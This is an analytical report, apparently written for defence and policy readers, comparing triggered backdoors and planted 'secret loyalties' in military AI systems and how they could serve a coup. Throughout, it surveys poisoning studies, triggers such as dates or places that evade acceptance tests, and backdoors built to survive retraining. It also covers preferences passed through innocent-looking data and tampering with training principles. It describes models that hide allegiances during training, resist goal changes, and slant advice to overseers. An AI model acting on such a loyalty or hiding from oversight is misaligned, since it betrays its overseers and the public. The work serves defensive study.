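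In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages of training, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean data for all later stages: fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The finished models were agents that type commands into a computer, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker.

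The backdoor survived, and it was strongest in the largest agent. When prompts contained the more effective of two triggers, that agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran it, and they were generally as capable as clean models. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining and emerged only when fine-tuning taught the model the format of an agent's work, so someone who audited only the pretrained model could have missed it.

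Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries is generous. That measure suits a thief who needs to get into one computer once, but a plotter who needs 20 units to move at the same moment would care about the success rate on a single try, which is lower. Even so, the result removes some of the reassurance that defenders could take from Souly's backdoor producing only gibberish. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 word pieces, the largest agent still sometimes ran the command. That is close to the amount in Souly's 250 documents, which came to about 420,000 word pieces.

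### Dates, places, languages and meanings

Hu and colleagues compared a trigger made of rare characters, which an attacker has to put in front of the agent, with ordinary text that appears without the attacker's help. The ordinary text was any file path containing the name of a particular company, as many paths on that company's own computers would. This trigger produced the 92.7% figure, compared with 10.5% for the rare string.

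The second kind of trigger is a condition that occurs in the model's normal surroundings, so the saboteur doesn't have to send anything. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists time, place, language, organisation, political context, the presence of a particular tool and a state that builds up over several messages among the possible conditions. The year in *Sleeper Agents* is a simple example. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) uses the speaker's identity.

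In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) built agents with backdoors triggered by a city, a range of network addresses, the language of a request or a stiffly formal style. The agents read the city and the network address in their standing instructions, which state where each user is. The payloads included deleting files, changing a bank password and transferring money. Nearly all the backdoors worked about 100% of the time and almost never fired by mistake.

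A prompt's meaning can also trigger a backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes triggers that depend on wording from triggers that depend on subject matter. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a certain instruction about ducks. It gave harmful answers 17.5% of the time with the original wording and 23.8% of the time with the phrase "it quacks like a duck", which it had not seen in training. Rewording every incoming message might therefore fail to stop a trigger based on meaning, though it would stop a codeword.

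Conditions such as a date or location work well as triggers in a military setting because the model often receives this information anyway. A staff agent's instructions routinely include the date, the unit and the user's role, and flight software receives its own coordinates. An outsider cannot easily insert a codeword into a classified network, but a condition is already present there and leaves no suspicious message for investigators to find. Acceptance trials take place on test ranges and on particular dates, so a backdoor that activates only in the centre of the capital could pass all of them.

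This gives the plotter less control over when the backdoor fires. If the coup is delayed by a week, a date trigger still fires on the original date. A place trigger might fire during a parade, and a language trigger would fire all day in an army that speaks that language. Requiring several conditions at once makes accidents rarer and testers less likely to set off the backdoor. But it also adds ways for the backdoor to fail during the coup, and the plotter can't rehearse without exposing it.

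As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public evidence of a complete attack in which a dormant behaviour spreads through many agents and a trigger then causes coordinated destruction. Researchers have, however, demonstrated most of the steps separately.

### Robots and teams of agents

Language-model agents give orders or advice, but a plotter may also want to corrupt the software that moves a machine. The nearest civilian evidence comes from robot arms, many of which now run on vision-language-action models. These models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Engineers train them on recorded demonstrations, which a saboteur can poison.

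*BadVLA* (2025) made such a model fail at its task whenever a certain block, mug or stick was in view, and the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in several simulated tests. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested backdoors on real arms. The experimenters altered five training episodes, a tenth of the total, and used everyday objects from the workspace as triggers. An arm dropped the part it was lifting in up to 10 of 10 trials when the trigger was in view, but otherwise sorted parts normally.

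*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that makes a robot carry out a complete alternative task, such as fetching and placing a cup when the instruction was to move a bowl. This is harder than making the robot fail. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, one simulated robot completed the saboteur's task in 86.4% of triggered trials and the proper task in 95.2% of clean ones. The average hijack success rate across four models and four sets of tasks was 78.2%, compared with about 15% at best for earlier methods with so little poisoned data. The paper also reports similar hijacks on a real robot.

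The 1% figure makes this attack look easier than it is. The saboteur also controls how the model trains on the demonstrations, so the experiment represents a corrupt vendor much better than an outsider who slips in a few bad recordings. These success rates also come from simulation, and an aircraft in bad weather is a much harder setting.

Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, planted a backdoor in one agent on a team that fought battles in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only its own surroundings. The trigger was a short sequence of movements by an enemy unit, which a human player can perform on purpose. On a map with eight friendly units, one team won 93.7% of its battles without the trigger and 3.1% with it.

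The other seven agents had no backdoor. After the trigger, the corrupted agent left the fight and wandered within sight of its teammates. Some followed it into bad positions, the team stopped concentrating its fire, and the enemy destroyed the team. Teams trained with a different algorithm did somewhat better, winning 18.4% of triggered battles on the same map.

This is the closest published analogue to uncrewed aircraft flying in formation, and it weakens the case for using several vendors as a safeguard, since one vendor's corrupted aircraft might disrupt a formation of uncorrupted ones. But the trigger required the enemy unit to be within very narrow distances for several steps in a row, and StarCraft gives each agent exact positions, while a radar track is much noisier. The result was also a lost battle, which would help an enemy more than it would help someone trying to seize a capital.

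### What retraining removes and what it leaves

Armed forces and their contractors will retrain most models to adapt them to military work or keep them current, so it is worth knowing how much this retraining happens to protect against backdoors.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, followed a backdoor through such a process. They planted it in three coding models, where a comment in a program caused the agent to send a file of passwords to an outsider. They then acted as an innocent developer, first fine-tuning the models on 5,000 records of good coding work and then applying reinforcement learning. The trigger appeared in neither stage. The success rates, each measured on 100 triggered cases, were:

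| Model size | Before retraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor as a side effect, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a variant with the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Souly and colleagues saw a similar slow decline when they continued pretraining on clean text.

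A backdoor that works 8% of the time would be useless for a coup that needs every vehicle to obey at once, but it could still be useful to a spy who can try again every day. The experiment is also an imperfect model of a careful saboteur, because planting the backdoor cut the 30-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of coding problems from 33.7% to 6.7%. Any buyer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop.

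Routine retraining protects reasonably well against a careless attacker but poorly against one who has planned for it. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model in advance to withstand retraining, the backdoor still worked in 74% of triggered cases after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 36%.

Defenders can also retrain a model specifically to remove a backdoor, but they can't train it to ignore a trigger they don't know. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a way around this on tool-using agents with 8 billion weights. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

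Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 runs. The original survived intact in 15 runs and in part in 10. In another 19, the old trigger set off the new payload, which is a bad outcome if the defender stops after this step. In the second step, the defender trained the agent to carry on with the user's task. The unknown backdoor's success rate then fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agent's ordinary performance dropped by about four percentage points.

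Backdoors were harder to remove when one model had several. When the experimenters planted two to four together, the first step erased only 36% of them. But training the model to ignore one that the defender already knew about removed 52 of the 60 others. Finding a single trigger in a fielded model would therefore help remove the model's other backdoors.

These are the most encouraging numbers for defenders so far, but they come from one model and one set of test tasks, and nobody had built the backdoors to resist removal. Huang, Puri and colleagues also found that a cleaned model's middle layers still reacted to the old trigger, although the agent no longer acted on it. The pirate-trained models had also stopped responding to their trigger, but further training brought the response back. Before its next monthly update, a ministry would want to know whether the same could happen to an agent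 cleaned in this way.

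## How a standing allegiance is trained and how broad it can become

To plant a backdoor, a saboteur only has to teach a model to connect a signal with an act. A standing allegiance requires much more of the model. The agent that runs the guard unit outside parliament would have to identify the general and the outcomes that serve him, recognize chances to help him, and do nothing when helping would expose it.

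Most of this is knowledge, and a large language model already has a lot of it. Its training text includes biographies of politicians and generals, histories of coups, and writing by lobbyists, propagandists and spies. If a user tells the model in a short prompt that it secretly serves a certain head of state, it can probably suggest plausible ways to help without any extra training. But it lacks the disposition to do so when nobody has asked. In the allegiance formula, knowledge lets the model estimate the principal's gain *P* and the risk *R*, while the disposition is the weight *λ*, which training has to raise from zero.

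*Loyal Agents* gives some support for treating loyalty and capability separately. In its experiments with openly loyal agents, usefulness to the user and discretion about the user's information improved together in models trained for loyalty. Control models trained only for capability showed the opposite pattern when they withheld information indiscriminately.

But a model knows far more about a president than about a colonel who has never been in the news, so a plot on the colonel's behalf would need training data that describes him. It is also unclear what "serving" somebody means. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden goals in AI, lists some of the ambiguities. A loyal model could follow its principal's instructions or promote the principal's values. Unlike a backdoor with a fixed payload, it also needs some way to handle wishes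 that conflict or change. For example, the general might want the parliament building cleared without bloodshed, and the deputies might refuse to leave.

The essay also describes shallower kinds of loyalty. A model might have an unjustifiably high opinion of someone, or it might work harder and ignore its usual limits when it thinks that person is making the request. Much of the evidence on planted loyalties concerns the first kind.

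### Lamerton and Roger's loyal models

The most direct evidence on training a loyalty comes from Lamerton and Roger. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, at sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They wanted the model to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even by violence or sabotage, when doing so would help one particular politician. In every other conversation, it was supposed to behave like an ordinary assistant.

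The training set contained 60,237 conversations, all written by other language models. In the positive examples, the user has extreme plans that would help the politician the model is meant to favor, and the assistant encourages them. The negative examples taught the model when to hold back, so the assistant refuses in all of them. Some look similar to the positive examples and involve the same politician, but the user has no extreme intent. In others, the user does have extreme intent but the politician is different.

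Lamerton and Roger tested the models on new conversations written by a language model that had produced none of the training data. In the table, activation selectivity is measured on conversations without the condition, and principal selectivity is measured on conversations with the wrong politician.

| Model | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
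| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no negative examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The largest model did no better than the smallest, although it has more than 20 times as many weights and presumably stores far more information about politics. A lack of political information therefore probably didn't limit these models.

The bottom row shows the result of training without negative examples. The model often encouraged users who wanted to help somebody else, mostly politicians who resembled the right one, so it seems to have learned loyalty to a political camp. The 81% may be slightly too low, because a language model graded the conversations and flagged too many. Lamerton and Roger think the true rate of activations for the wrong politician was closer to 13 in 100 than 19.

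They also trained three 7-billion-weight models on data that was mostly ordinary chat, with poisoned examples making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. Each model saw a poisoned example roughly 48,000 times. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the conversations where it was meant to appear, with no clear trend. Surrounding a fixed amount of poison with more clean data therefore did little to weaken the loyalty, much as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

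For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor into the 7-billion-weight model. The trigger was a sentence about being fed up with a sunset, and the payload was a declaration of love for the politician. The payload rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 examples and reached 100% by 896. The loyalty reached 70% only after training on the whole set of about 60,000 conversations.

That is a ratio of nearly 70 to 1, but I would not put much weight on it as a measure of difficulty.

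At 896 examples, the backdoor still often activated on inputs without the trigger. The share of such inputs that set it off peaked at 21% after about 1,024 examples and fell to 1% only by 16,000. Training a backdoor about as selective as the loyalty therefore took perhaps a quarter as many examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyal behaviour, but the loyalty's activation condition was also much harder to recognise than a fixed sentence, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

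### Why this loyalty is narrow

These models fall between a triggered backdoor and a standing allegiance because, as Lamerton and Roger explain, they respond to a flexible condition with behaviour fixed in advance. A military counterpart would be a staff agent that encourages any officer already considering a mutiny to benefit the general, but never seeks out such officers.

The training also doesn't require the models to weigh the risk of exposure. The negative examples train them to stay quiet in certain kinds of conversation, which is different from staying quiet because an inspector may be reading. So the experiment barely tests the hardest parts of a standing allegiance, which are choosing the means and judging the danger of exposure.

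The behaviour was less reliable in freer conversations. The three main models showed the loyalty in 40–50% of conversations with an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition. The models trained on diluted poison hardly ever showed it. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could close this gap. In September 2026, other experimenters reported that further training had made a small model of this kind help its politician in more varied ways.

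### How much harder is a broad loyalty?

Researchers disagree about how much data it would take to train a broad loyalty. Some think it would take far more than a backdoor, because the model has to pursue a goal in situations that its training never covered. A model trained on examples of an agent adjusting duty rosters for a general may learn only to adjust rosters. Teaching it the underlying goal might take a great many examples in varied settings, and examples of scheming look suspicious to anyone who reads them.

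Others think a standing allegiance would be fairly easy to train. Language models have learned from the writing of many people who push an agenda while pretending to be neutral, and can already imitate them. On this view, training only has to select one of these characters, so a modest amount of data should be enough for any reasonably famous principal.

Work by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 is the best evidence for the second view. They fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking facts about Adolf Hitler's life that didn't include his name, and it began to answer as Hitler, supplying his opinions from what it already knew. They could also restrict this behaviour to requests that asked for a particular format. In a related effect, which they call an inductive backdoor, a model infers a hidden behaviour from examples that are each innocent. But playing a famous man in conversation is much easier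 than secretly working for him over several weeks.

Emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code also came to endorse violence, is another case of narrow data producing a broad disposition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, since a model can be badly misaligned on some questions and not on others. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. Where a new disposition appears may therefore depend on the starting model as well as the data, which would make it harder for a saboteur to train in one particular disposition.

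### Preferences carried by innocent-looking data

Two sets of experiments suggest that training a loyalty may not require suspicious data, which would make it harder for people or programs that read the data to stop it.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait produces data unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on the data picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises their finding that number sequences can carry the trait, as long as teacher and student share a base model. Other researchers have since passed on backdoors in this way. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed that number sequences can pass on a preference for an animal, with some differences in the size of the effect.

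However, the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when fine-tuning trained a small add-on to the weights, a common way to save money, but not when it changed all the weights. The effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. A military integrator would normally write its own system prompt, which might suppress a trait by accident. But Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models through a fine-tuning service whose methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same limits apply there.

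Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that a favourable opinion can also cross between unrelated models. The students learned from short answers to everyday questions, written by a model that favoured a target such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. Filters had removed every reference to the target that they could detect. The team then asked the students to name their favourites:

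| Student model | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 96% | 12% |

Student models trained on clean data named neither. When Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, it still flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. They also made the preference for Catholicism appear only when Reagan was mentioned. Making a preference for Reagan appear only when Catholicism was mentioned worked much worse.

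As the table shows, the method works erratically. Tests on 30 public figures were similarly unpredictable, although training tended to work better for figures the model already favored. Success also depended on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this kind of attack, and most of the training sets tested were entirely poisoned.

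Liking Reagan is also very different from working for him. A staff agent with a high opinion of the general would not necessarily delay a report to protect him. Banerjee and Aarne consider a systematic political slant the least worrying form of subversion, since standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily.

Present evidence suggests that a little data can change a model's whole character, as those who expect a loyalty to be easy to train believe. But they have not shown that it can give a model a chosen goal that the model hides and pursues with judgement. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Kwon and colleagues, still treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a loyal model that decides for itself when to act or what to do.

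### When the model learns the wrong loyalty

A model misgeneralises when it learns something that fits the training examples but differs from what its trainer intended. The model that became loyal to a political camp is a mild case, and a military case could be worse. Suppose every training example shows the general as commander of the capital's garrison. The examples fit loyalty to the man and loyalty to the post equally well, so if the president dismisses him on the eve of the coup, the agent may start serving his replacement.

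The agent also has to recognise its principal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that the agent might use a password, test whether the person knows something only the principal would know, or recognise the principal's writing style. Writing style would be a poor guide in an army, where staff officers draft most of a general's messages.

According to the same essay, anyone who plants a loyalty must solve a version of the alignment problem (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) and be confident of having solved it. Otherwise, the plotter could hand power to machines that seem loyal but pursue other goals, and both the plotter and the defenders would lose. This risk ought to discourage a cautious plotter, but the author suspects that many attackers would accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

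So far, misgeneralisation has not been much of an obstacle. When trained with negative examples, Lamerton and Roger's models almost never helped the wrong politician. But those models had only one task. A model with a broader allegiance would face many more situations where its training examples did not determine what it should do, and a plotter could hardly train it on the most important one in advance.

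### What later training does to an allegiance

Lamerton and Roger trained the loyalty into the model after its ordinary training and did not report how further training would affect it. Backdoor experiments such as *Sleeper Agents* are an imperfect guide to that effect, because clean training data rarely contains the trigger and so does little to directly train away the behavior it triggers.

A standing allegiance can affect ordinary work. Whenever it makes an answer worse than the one the trainers want, training discourages it, so open favouritism should fade fairly quickly. The allegiance may last if the model behaves perfectly during training because it suspects it is being watched, since there is then no error to correct. This would require a model that can recognise training and has a reason to hide its allegiance, which is well beyond what the narrow experiments produced.

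A plotter could try to keep later training from weakening the allegiance by adding it last. But armed forces update their models often, so more training would soon follow. The plotter could instead train the model to resist changes to its goals, but it might then resist the plotter too if he changed his plans or needed to fix a fault.

### Passing an allegiance to the next model

If a plotter wants an allegiance to last for years, it has to survive retraining and also carry over to the successor model, because the vendor eventually replaces the original.

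A capable model might deliberately pass its allegiance on to later models. In his paper for Forethought, Davidson worries about a scenario in which AI systems do almost all AI research and a secretly loyal model tampers with development so that later models share its loyalty. Kwon and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly automate the development of their successors. The agent that directs the guard unit's vehicles has no access to its successor's training, but a coding agent at the vendor might, as might a military agent that labels field data for the next version.

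An allegiance could also pass from one model to another unintentionally, because developers often train new models on the output of old ones. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured this with a harmless trait. They gave a Qwen model with 7 billion weights a preference for owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. That copy then wrote numbers for the next copy, and so on for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time. The next generation mentioned them 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%. The untouched original never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

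When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but a probe still detected on every question that their internal activity had shifted towards the first model's. A model can therefore show no sign of a trait in its answers and still carry some of it. It is not yet known whether such a model would pass the trait on.

These chains were favourable cases. The team chose two of the three starting models because so much of their output was usable, and a chain whose starting model answered mostly in words passed nothing on. Every generation also began from the same original model, whereas a vendor's next product may have a new base and learn from many other sources. The owl experiment therefore gives little evidence on whether an allegiance would survive such a change, or the Pentagon's switch to other vendors. *Phantom Transfer* is more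 relevant to those cases, but it covers only one step.

A grader can also pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented words or numbers, which a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal then scored. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, material and animals, the student's preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny. A roughly typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, which is much less than a seven-percentage-point change in the student's answers. Judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced what students said.

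Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Using another vendor's model as the judge might therefore be a simple precaution, although these experiments only tested student models with fewer than 2 billion weights.

### Tampering with the written principles

Some developers train a model on a written set of principles, often called a constitution. A language model uses the principles to criticise or grade thousands of answers, and the model being trained gradually learns to follow them. A plotter who altered the principles would not need to write any loyalty data, because the developer's own process would produce it. Principles are meant to apply in situations nobody foresaw, so altering them might also avoid the difficulty of turning examples into a general goal. For example, a sentence giving one office's orders priority in an emergency could affect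 decisions ranging from duty rosters to the use of force.

A constitution is short enough for people to read, unlike a file of weights or a million training examples. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* recommends that several people approve any change and that developers use cryptography to protect the text from tampering. Reviewers have to check the copy that the training program loads, since an insider could show them a clean one. A ministry would also want to know which model does the grading, because a grader with a secret loyalty could deliberately misapply honest principles.

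## What each gives a plotter who wants to use an automated force

A plotter who has corrupted a model still has to win a coup with it. How much a backdoor or a standing allegiance would help depends on why coups succeed, and superior force explains less of their success than one might expect.

### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied the question in *Seizing Power* (2014), using a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and long interviews with people who had taken part in coups in Ghana. Earlier writers had treated a coup either as a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as a violent election, won by the side with more support. Singh thinks it is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

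Officers want to be on the winning side, and most dread a civil war, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the Ghanaians Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with their choice.

To see how this can happen, suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at −10, and dislikes this coup enough to subtract 2 for joining it. If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, joining is worth 20*p* − 12 and staying loyal is worth 10 − 20*p*, so joining is better once *p* passes 0.55. An officer with no objection to the coup would join at 0.50, so the dislike hardly matters compared with the estimate of *p*. That estimate depends mostly on what other officers, who are making the same calculation, seem likely to do.

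Plotters therefore try to raise everybody's estimate at once. They typically seize the main broadcaster and announce that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook explains as bluffing officers into believing that most of the army has changed sides. The announcement has to be public because, as Singh stressed in an interview, *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), each commander must know that the others have heard the same thing. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often, which Singh attributes to generals' greater influence over what other officers believe.

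A government can use the same mechanism. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos opposed a coup on television in his uniform and medals. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz notes that the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed although all the high-level officers supported it. Boris Yeltsin's side spread word that troops were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey, and they called off the attack on parliament.

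Orbach objects that seven of the eight case studies behind Singh's theory come from Ghana and that the database omits earlier coups in which ideology was decisive. In February 1936, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo and undecided generals were starting to favor them when the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Orbach also points to Turkey in 2016, where the plotters took over a major television station but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Rabinowitz adds that an attempt in Ghana in 1967 collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, who had been winning the contest over information. Singh's account seems right about undecided officers but is less informative about people who will refuse whatever they expect others to do, and a few of those people can be enough to stop a coup.

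### What automation changes

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that military automation would remove the need for willing soldiers. In Singh's terms, a corrupted vehicle has no estimate of *p*, so the plotters don't need to raise one. Corrupted vehicles also raise the estimates of people nearby, because an officer who sees hundreds of them around parliament has reason to think the coup is winning.

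Davidson takes this further in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He argues that secret loyalty to a plotter in 10% of a force's AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and a cautious developer might well meet it by training military systems to stop when lawful authority is in dispute. Such training would be sensible for each machine but would help a plotter who controls the rest.

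The payload can also be inaction. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that an army can betray a ruler by staging a coup or by failing to defend him against an uprising or rebellion. The robot experiments suggest that making a machine fail is easier than making it complete a task the saboteur chose. A failure is also easier to mistake for a breakdown. Defenders who search only for hidden attacks could therefore miss the simpler threat that a loyal brigade's vehicles will not start.

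Forethought describes four ways to seize power with fully autonomous military systems, and hidden behaviours matter to them in different degrees:

| Route | How the plotter gains control | Where a hidden behaviour fits |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The systems openly obey one leader, who orders the coup | Not needed |
| Secret loyalties | The systems serve someone outside the chain of command | A standing or triggered allegiance |
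| Hacking | An intruder disables some systems and takes over others | A backdoor could be a ready-made way in |
| Secret build-out | A company or official quickly builds a private force | Not needed in that force, but could keep the regular army from intervening |

A backdoor with a fixed payload has no category of its own here. The saboteur plants it during training, as with a loyalty, but anyone with the codeword can use it, as with a software vulnerability. Forethought's scenarios don't always separate backdoors from loyalties. In one, the head of a national AI project has a "backdoor" put into every new system, which creates an army of robots loyal to him personally. Forethought also writes that secretly loyal systems could be ordered to act at any time. The principal would need a way to reach them and prove who he is, so Forethought may often mean something closer to a triggered allegiance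 than to a standing one.

### The two compared point by point

| | Triggered backdoor | Standing allegiance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The plotter sends the signal, or fixes a condition during training | The model judges when to act |
| Accomplices on the night | Someone who can deliver the signal | None, in principle |
| Channel | The signal must reach every unit | The model needs news of events |
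| Change of plan | Same act regardless | The model can choose another act |
| Use before the coup | Very little | Slanted advice, postings and supplies |
| Rivals | Can use a stolen codeword | Have to impersonate the principal |
| Principal dies | Works for whoever knows the codeword | Unpredictable |
| Principal changes aims | The plotter can withhold the signal | The model may pursue the old aims |

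A codeword solves Singh's coordination problem within the automated part of the force, because every unit that receives it starts at once, whatever the others do. A standing allegiance brings the problem back, because each agent judges the risk of discovery from what it can see. In the made-up scores for the guard unit, clearing the building beats refusing only while the risk score is below 10. An agent outside parliament might put the risk at 8 and one across the river at 12, so the first would move alone. Copies of a model tend to make the same choice when they have the same information, but 300 units in different places seldom have the same information. A triggered allegiance would combine a common start with freedom to improvise, which makes it the most worrying of the three if anyone can build it.

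A plotter still needs some accomplices with either mechanism. Forethought thinks it would currently be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the technical work is so extensive. The people who might refuse or talk are then the vendor's engineers instead of military officers. Forethought expects this check to weaken as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. A simple backdoor needs less training data and probably fewer helpers, but anyone who learns the codeword can leak it.

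A codeword also has to reach every unit. If jamming, a message filter or a dead radio blocks it, some units will keep behaving normally. A trigger tied to a date or place avoids this problem, but the plotter gives up control over the timing. A standing allegiance needs no codeword, but the agent still needs news to tell a coup from a drill. It relies on the same reports as everyone else, so false ones could make it act a month early or fail to act during the coup.

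In the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, a backdoor with a fixed payload could have sent vehicles to a television station, as the soldiers did, but it could not have adapted when the president addressed the country by phone. A model loyal to the plotters might have noticed the call and looked for a way to counter it. But the same judgement might equally have led it to decide that the coup was lost and to abandon it, because the plotters would now gain most from looking innocent.

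Codeword backdoors and standing allegiances differ most in the months before a coup. A backdoor does nothing until somebody uses the codeword. A staff agent with a standing allegiance could draft shortlists that put the general's friends in command near the capital, and send spare parts to their brigades first. Singh's finding about rank suggests this would matter, because by the night of the coup the faction would hold more of the posts from which officers can influence one another. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could lead intelligence analysts to systematically underestimate a foreign adversary. The same slant could lead them to dismiss signs of a domestic plot as barracks gossip.

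During the coup itself, a corrupted adviser could also help plotters win support by making officers believe the coup already has it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that most officers rely on for advice, and it tells all of them at the same moment that the army supports the coup. This may be less effective than the public broadcasts Singh describes, because an officer reading advice on a private screen can't see what colleagues have been told. But if the officers all know that everyone consults the same system, as many of Maven's 100,000 users might assume, its assessment works almost like a broadcast. A plotter could do this with one trigger and one prepared falsehood, without giving the model a standing allegiance.

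Rivals are a greater danger to a plotter who relies on a codeword. Matsuoka notes that the person who sets off a dormant behaviour need not be the one who planted it, and that someone may discover or reuse the trigger long afterwards. A competing faction or a foreign intelligence service could therefore take over the plotter's backdoor, or trigger it at an uneventful time just to expose him.

The effect of the principal's death is harder to predict. Orbach writes that in July 1944 both the conspirators against Hitler and their opponents believed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive, and the plot fell apart once it was clear that he had survived. Human loyalty to a leader often lapses or passes to somebody else when the leader dies, but nobody knows what a trained allegiance would do. A model that follows the general's instructions would stop receiving them,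 while one that promotes his values might continue to do so for years. The second model might even work against the general during his lifetime if he made peace with the government. A backdoor stays in the weights, and in every copy of them, after its owner dies, even if he told no one the codeword.

Discovering a standing loyalty also gives investigators a suspect, the person it benefits, whereas a backdoor's nonsense codeword doesn't identify anyone. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee counts it as an advantage for defenders that every loyalty has an attacker behind it, whom investigators can dismiss or prosecute once they have traced the loyalty back. But the beneficiary may not be the attacker, since a rival could plant a clumsy loyalty to the general to ruin him.

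### Which models can hold which

*How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* likens a backdoor to a reflex and describes a loyalty as requiring deliberation. Of the three kinds of military model, only language-model agents could plausibly deliberate.

| Model | Triggered backdoor | Standing allegiance | Possible effect in a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recogniser | Yes | Hardly | Misses or mislabels marked vehicles |
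| Control policy for a vehicle or aircraft | Yes | Hardly | Stops, strays or carries out a set manoeuvre |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Narrow forms so far, in small models | Slanted plans, false reports, unlawful orders |

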